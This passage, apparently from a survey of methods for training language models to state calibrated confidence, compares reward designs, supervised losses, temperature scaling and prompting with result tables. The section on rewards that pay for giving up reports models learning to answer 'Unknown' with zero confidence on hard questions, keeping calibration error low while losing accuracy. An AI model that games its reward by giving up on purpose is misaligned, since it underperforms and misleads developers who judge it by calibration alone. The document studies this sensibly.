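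The comparison also puts the confidence reward at a disadvantage, because in MASCAL that reward trains the written analysis and so affects the number only indirectly, while the calibration loss acts on the number itself. In the version in the last row, the model writes its confidence as text, as in RLCR, so the direct loss can't be used. Compared with correctness-only RL, this version improved the final Brier score from 0.450 to 0.302 in handoff and from 0.261 to 0.117 in mathematics, but worsened it from 0.227 to 0.250 in logic. A confidence reward alone can evidently provide some of the improvement, though less reliably than with direct supervision.

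### Longer chains and smaller models

Errors can build up as answers pass through more agents. Fan and colleagues took agents trained on questions with one handoff and used them on questions that needed two or three, without further training.

| | Two handoffs: accuracy | Brier score | Three handoffs: accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only RL | 32.39% | 0.521 | 17.21% | 0.674 |
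| MASCAL | 37.85% | 0.190 | 20.19% | 0.174 |
| MASCAL's accuracy stated every time | 37.85% | 0.235 | 20.19% | 0.161 |

The correctness-only system became badly overconfident as its accuracy fell. MASCAL's Brier score hardly changed, which Fan and colleagues take as a sign that its calibration transferred. But a low Brier score is easier to get when nearly every answer is wrong. With three handoffs, MASCAL scored slightly worse than it would have by stating 20% confidence every time, although its AUROC of 0.76 shows that it still ranked its answers well. Its confidence was probably too high on average, since it had trained on questions it answered correctly much more often.

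The method also worked with smaller models. In handoff, accuracy rose from 40.01% to 46.82% with Qwen3-1.7B and from 41.08% to 51.24% with Qwen3-4B. The smallest model's final confidence had an AUROC of 0.50 after correctness-only RL and 0.71 with MASCAL.

In each of these systems, all agents started from the same base model. Fan and colleagues leave teams of different models to future work, so it is still unknown whether a downstream agent that learned to trust an 80% from one model would respond sensibly to an 80% from another.

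## Where does confidence training fail, and do simpler corrections do as well?

Some confidence rewards encourage a model to give up on hard questions. Others are sound but have little effect, either because the model almost never outputs a lower percentage during training or because it writes its confidence as text, which training can adjust only indirectly. Developers have a fix for each problem. In the few available comparisons, simpler corrections matched or beat reinforcement learning (RL) on calibration, but RL was better at ranking answers to unfamiliar questions.

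### Rewards that pay for giving up

RLCR's reward encourages a model to try to answer correctly and report its confidence honestly, because the reward for a right answer outweighs the Brier penalty. Tan and colleagues tested a penalty twice as large, which creates the same incentives as halving the reward for a right answer. With this larger penalty, a model that has a probability *p* of being right and reports it honestly gets an average reward of 2*p*² − *p*. When *p* is 30%, that is −0.12, while a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0. Answering wrongly on purpose therefore gets a higher average reward whenever *p* is below 50%.

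The researchers trained Qwen2.5-3B on two mathematics sets, BigMath and DeepMath, and on two versions of HotpotQA, one of them with two paragraphs of source text removed from each question. They also ran some of the tests on Qwen3-4B and Gemma 4 E2B. The table shows Qwen2.5-3B's accuracy, with the HotpotQA columns labeled by how many of the two necessary paragraphs were left.

| Reward | HotpotQA, both left | One left | None left | BigMath, hardest third | DeepMath, hardest third |
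|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 32.3% | 41.9% |
| RLCR | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 31.2% | 39.8% |
| Double Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 31.9% | 0.0% |
| Logarithmic penalty | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 27.5% | 0.0% |

With the double penalty, the model lost about a sixth of its right answers when given both paragraphs and more than half when given neither. One would expect this if it gave up mainly on hard questions. By the end of training, it sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0. On DeepMath, its expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.005 even though it got almost nothing right, so a developer who tracked only calibration error would have judged the training very successful.

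The formula shows when giving up earns more reward, but not whether a model will discover that strategy. The double penalty barely reduced accuracy on the hardest third of BigMath, even though the model got most of those questions wrong. Tan and colleagues leave the reason to future work.

A smaller penalty removes most of the incentive to give up on hard questions. With the logarithmic penalty multiplied by about 0.19, giving up raised the expected reward only when the model had roughly a 1% chance or less of answering correctly, and accuracy on all four sets stayed close to the level from correctness-only training.

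### Rewards that lean one way

A reward can favour honest confidence estimates and still penalise overconfidence and underconfidence unequally. Tan and colleagues designed several such rewards and ordered them from those that penalise overconfidence less to those that penalise underconfidence less. The table shows the average reward a model loses by stating 80% or 40% confidence in an answer that has a 60% chance of being right. The last two columns show average confidence minus accuracy after training, in percentage points.

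| Reward | Loss from stating 80% | Loss from stating 40% | BigMath | DeepMath |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0 | 0 | +32 | +57 |
| Overconfidence-1000 | 0.005 | 0.007 | +18 | +8 |
| Overconfidence-4 | 0.020 | 0.028 | +4 | +1 |
| RLCR | 0.040 | 0.040 | +2 | −1 |
| Underconfidence-4 | 0.065 | 0.043 | −4 | −4 |
| Brier-log hybrid | 0.077 | 0.038 | +1 | −3 |

The results follow the predicted order only roughly. Most of the improvement came from having a substantial penalty at all, and the choice among the last four rewards changed average confidence by only a few points. With the last reward, the model's accuracy on DeepMath was 26%, compared with 42% with the correctness-only reward. The theory doesn't predict this drop, since the model never gains by giving up under the last reward.

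A small average gap can hide large errors in both directions. On BigMath, the RLCR model's average confidence was 9 points too low on the easiest third of the questions and 19 points too high on the hardest third.

### Models that rarely try a lower number

*On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) traces such errors to the confidence levels the model tended to output before training. The researchers sampled ten responses per mathematics question from Qwen3-8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses had a stated confidence below 50%, and most wrong answers also had high stated confidence.

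Reinforcement learning can reward only what the model tries. Wang and colleagues show that, in a simplified model of training, the push towards any confidence value is

probability of stating it × (its expected reward − the average reward)

Suppose an answer has a 40% chance of being right, and the model states 95% confidence on 98% of its tries and 50% on the rest. Under the Brier score, 50% does much better, but the model states it so rarely that training pushes only weakly towards it. The push is the 0.02 probability of stating 50% times its 0.287 advantage over the model's average score, or about 0.006. If the model stated each value half the time, the push would be 0.073, about 13 times as strong. At the original 2% rate, 85% of groups of eight responses would contain no 50%, so the update could not compare 95% with a better figure.

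Training Qwen3-8B with RLCR lowered its calibration error but did not raise its AUROC, and the model still used only a few confidence values per question. Its accuracy was 39 points lower on MinervaMath than on the easier MATH-500, but its average confidence was only about 10 points lower.

This habit slows training but doesn't block it. RLCR still cut Qwen3-8B's ECE on mathematics from 0.344 to 0.145. Guo and colleagues trained a Llama model with the same reward, and its average confidence fell from 87% to 40%.

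The proposed fix, CalibSFT, is a round of supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning:

1. The model answers each training question 50 times, and a program marks the answers.
2. Each response gets the same kind of target confidence as in DCPO, halfway between the question's success rate and the response's own result (1 or 0).
3. The researchers draw equal numbers of responses for each target value. Otherwise, 61% of the targets would be exactly 0% or 100%.
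4. The model learns the target confidence from all the responses, but learns reasoning and answers only from the right ones.

Wang and colleagues then applied five RL methods to Qwen3-8B, with and without CalibSFT, and tested the resulting models on eight sets of mathematics questions and eight of other questions. CoCA and C3RL are further methods that train correctness and confidence together. Each cell gives the result without CalibSFT, then with it.

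| Method | Mathematics: ECE | AUROC | Other questions: ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 0.344, 0.142 | 0.72, 0.80 | 0.469, 0.255 | 0.66, 0.61 |
| RLCR | 0.145, 0.086 | 0.82, 0.86 | 0.312, 0.182 | 0.69, 0.71 |
| Rewarding Doubt | 0.169, 0.143 | 0.81, 0.87 | 0.240, 0.189 | 0.70, 0.74 |
| CoCA | 0.200, 0.185 | 0.81, 0.86 | 0.241, 0.189 | 0.67, 0.71 |
| DCPO | 0.122, 0.104 | 0.78, 0.85 | 0.324, 0.173 | 0.68, 0.73 |
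| C3RL | 0.281, 0.144 | 0.68, 0.80 | 0.480, 0.174 | 0.62, 0.63 |

CalibSFT improved every method on both measures, and average accuracy rose by more than a point. The gain on questions outside mathematics matters more, because the models had trained only on mathematics. Without CalibSFT, all five methods had worse Brier scores on those questions (0.251 to 0.455) than they would have had by stating their average accuracy every time (about 0.246). With CalibSFT, all five scored better than they would have by stating a constant confidence.

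The first row bears on whether RL is needed. CalibSFT alone had about the same ECE as RLCR alone on mathematics, and a lower one on the other questions. But its AUROC on those other questions fell below the untrained model's, so the training lowered the model's stated confidence there while making it worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones. The RL methods had higher AUROC. RLCR also raised accuracy on mathematics to 65%, compared with 59% for CalibSFT alone.

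### Training a written number

*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* argues that part of the problem is the written number itself, whatever the reward.

One problem is random variation in the confidence a model states. Suppose a response has a 60% chance of being correct, and the model writes 50% half the time and 70% the other half. Its average is right, but every number is 10 points off, which worsens its expected Brier score by 0.01. A model can avoid this by always writing the same number for a given response. In practice, models trained with correctness-only RL, RLCR and DCPO used so few confidence values that right and wrong answers often received the same one.

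The other drawback is that the training signal is indirect. When a model writes "90%", the reward scores that number but doesn't indicate whether 80% would have been better. Training can determine that only by sampling both answers and comparing their rewards. If the confidence were instead a continuous value, say 0.9 with a target of 0.6, the squared error would have a slope of 2 × (0.9 − 0.6) = 0.6. A single response would then be enough to determine which way to adjust the confidence and how strongly.

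The paper's alternative, CREDO, takes the confidence from the relative probability of two reserved tokens, as MASCAL does. A squared-error loss trains that value directly, while reinforcement learning trains the answer and the written discussion of its uncertainty. CREDO also gives surprising results more weight in training, so a wrong answer with 90% confidence counts for more than one with 20%.

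The table compares versions of Qwen3-8B on mathematics. CREDO's first three figures come from one training run, and the other figures are averages over three runs.

| Training | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy on the most confident half | Usable thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness-only RL | 70.6% | 0.199 | 0.775 | 92.7% | 21 |
| RLCR | 68.2% | 0.159 | 0.831 | 95.2% | 15 |
| DCPO | 72.2% | 0.217 | 0.848 | 95.8% | 22 |
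| CREDO | 75.3% | 0.094 | 0.933 | 98.6% | 372 |

The last column matters to someone who wants to accept answers with confidence above a cutoff and check the rest. With RLCR, there were only 15 possible cutoffs.

To remove random variation without retraining, the researchers replaced each confidence number the finished baseline models wrote with the average of the numbers the model might have written, weighted by their probabilities. AUROC rose from 0.775 to 0.864 for the correctness-only model and from 0.831 to 0.852 for RLCR, but RLCR's ECE hardly changed (0.159 to 0.163). Random variation therefore obscures some of a model's information about its errors, while poor calibration comes mostly from the training.

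Removing CREDO's direct loss made its calibration much worse in both mathematics and programming. MASCAL's calibration also depended mainly on a supervised loss. In both systems, reinforcement learning contributed less to calibration than the overall results might suggest.

### Optimising the score directly

If the right answer is known and the model only has to assign probabilities to listed options, a developer can apply a scoring rule to those probabilities without reinforcement learning. *Narrow Decision Models* (Antunes, Schmith and colleagues, 2026) makes this argument about a model that sends court documents to the right office.

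In the reinforcement learning version, the model picks an option at random according to its probabilities. Its reward is 1 for a right choice or 0 for a wrong one, minus the probability it gave that option. Suppose it gives the right office 80% and the only other office 20%. If it picks the right one, the reward is 0.2, and if it picks the wrong one, the reward is −0.2. Both results push the probability of the right office upwards, with a strength of 0.25 in the first case and 1 in the second. The average push is

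0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 1 = 0.4

This is exactly half the update from differentiating the Brier score directly. Differentiating directly gives the same direction every time, with no random variation from the choice of option. Antunes and colleagues therefore see no reason to use reinforcement learning when the labels are known. Their argument is mathematical, and they did not run reinforcement learning for comparison.

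The argument applies only to a model that gives its probabilities in one step. A reasoning model first writes a long text, and a program can score the final answer but can't differentiate that score with respect to the text. Such a model still needs reinforcement learning, or examples to imitate, to improve its reasoning, but a direct loss can train its confidence, as in CREDO.

### A direct comparison on one model

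*SanSi* (Gan, Lee and Kang, 2026) tests the two approaches on a 1.4-billion-parameter model that chooses among listed options without writing text. The model passes each question through the same layers eight times before giving its final probabilities. The supervised version trained on the sum of the logarithmic and Brier scores. The RL version used the same sum for the first 200 of 1,000 steps, then switched to the reward that Antunes and colleagues describe, sampling 32 choices per question after each pass.

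| | Supervised | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|
| ECE in the three runs | 0.099, 0.100, 0.079 | 0.093, 0.071, 0.064 |
| Average ECE | 0.093 | 0.076 |
| Accuracy | 72.0% | 71.7% |
| AUROC, right against wrong answers | 0.795 | 0.793 |
| Confident answers when key evidence was missing | 17.5% | 21.6% |

Reinforcement learning (RL) gave better calibration in all three pairs of runs, but if the two methods were equally good, this would still happen by chance one time in eight. The RL model was somewhat worse at identifying questions that lacked the evidence needed to answer them.

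The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, because the two versions also optimised different scores. After the first 200 steps, the RL version optimised only the Brier score, while the supervised version continued to optimise the logarithmic score as well. A supervised version that optimised only the Brier score would have been a fairer match. Another supervised version, which applied the loss only after the final pass, had an ECE of 0.073, slightly better than the RL version's.

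Two corrections that required no further training reduced calibration error more. Averaging the probabilities from the eight passes cut the supervised model's ECE from 0.093 to 0.044 and needed no labels. Temperature scaling, which divides the model's internal scores by a single number fitted on questions with known answers, cut it to 0.026. With SanSi's value of about 1.47, a probability of 90% on a two-option question becomes 82%.

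Temperature scaling worked less well when the questions changed. After scaling, ECE was 0.024 on new questions from the training sources but 0.067 on harder or reworded versions of familiar tasks. Scaling also did not improve the model's ability to recognise missing evidence. Widening ranges with conformal methods has the same weakness with changed questions, because it assumes that future questions resemble the known ones.

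Antunes and colleagues warn that fitting a temperature can also fail if the model happens to get every question in the fitting sample right. The best temperature is then close to zero, which would make the model almost certain about everything, so they set a lower limit on the temperature.

These results agree with Amazon's finding that supervised fine-tuning gave better calibration than RL that rewarded only correctness. SanSi is the harder test of supervised training because its RL reward also scores the probabilities.

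### Showing a model its past errors

A developer who can't change a model's weights can try changing the prompt. In *REHEARSE* (Fang, Zhao and colleagues, 2025, revised 2026), the model first plays a 50-round game with four-option questions about common misconceptions. For each answer, it states a confidence between 25% and 99% and gets a score. A right answer earns 55 points at 90% confidence and 60 at 99%, while a wrong answer loses 87 points at 90% and 187 at 99%.

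The record of the game then goes into the prompt before every new question. It lists each choice, confidence, right answer and score, with a running label such as "overconfident". The prompt also includes an instruction to think step by step.

The researchers tested Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 27B, gpt-oss-20B and o3-mini on academic, trivia and school mathematics questions. The table gives the averages.

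| Prompt | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain question | 63.5% | 0.311 | 0.641 |
| With the game record | 62.6% | 0.279 | 0.658 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 77.8% | 0.166 | 0.692 |
| With both | 77.4% | 0.130 | 0.677 |

Most of the improvement came from step-by-step reasoning, which also raised accuracy by 14 points. Adding the game record lowered the ECE by a further 0.036, while accuracy and AUROC fell slightly. The record seems to make models' stated confidence more realistic overall, without helping them tell which of their answers are wrong. For o3-mini, which already reasons before answering, the record alone gave the lowest ECE (0.080, compared with 0.101 for the plain question).

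The scoring rule may not matter much. Fang and colleagues replaced the logarithmic score with a linear one that, at each confidence level, adds as much for a right answer as it subtracts for a wrong one. This rule isn't proper, although they call it that. If an answer has a 60% chance of being right, stating 99% confidence gives the best average score. The results were still nearly as good, with an ECE only 0.011 higher on average. The models were probably responding to the list of mistakes and the "overconfident" label rather than maximizing their score.

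A record of 10 rounds worked about as well as a record of 50. On academic questions, Llama's calibration was worse with a record of 100 rounds (expected calibration error 0.382) than with a record of 50 (0.329).

### What each correction needs

| Correction | Questions with known answers | Access to the model | Dependence on similar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging over passes or possible numbers | None | Its probabilities | Low |
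| Temperature scaling | A separate sample | Its probabilities | High |
| Game record in the prompt | 10 to 50 | Prompt only | Moderate: the bias must carry over |
| Supervised confidence training | A training set | Its weights | High for ranking answers |
| RL with a confidence reward | A training set or observed outcomes | Its weights | Moderate |

Temperature scaling is the natural first choice for a fixed model that answers one familiar kind of question, because it takes little compute and the developer can check the result on a second sample. It can't help much if the model is nearly as confident in its wrong answers as in its right ones.

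Reinforcement learning has an advantage when the developer wants to improve a model's reasoning and confidence estimates together, or expects the model to face unfamiliar questions. In tests by Wang and colleagues, supervised training followed by reinforcement learning gave the best results.

It also suits cases where nobody knows the right answer in advance. If a system sends a court document to one office, the office's response shows whether that choice was right. If it was wrong, the response doesn't show which office should have received the document, so supervised training has no complete label to use. The response is still enough to compute a reward for the choice the system made.
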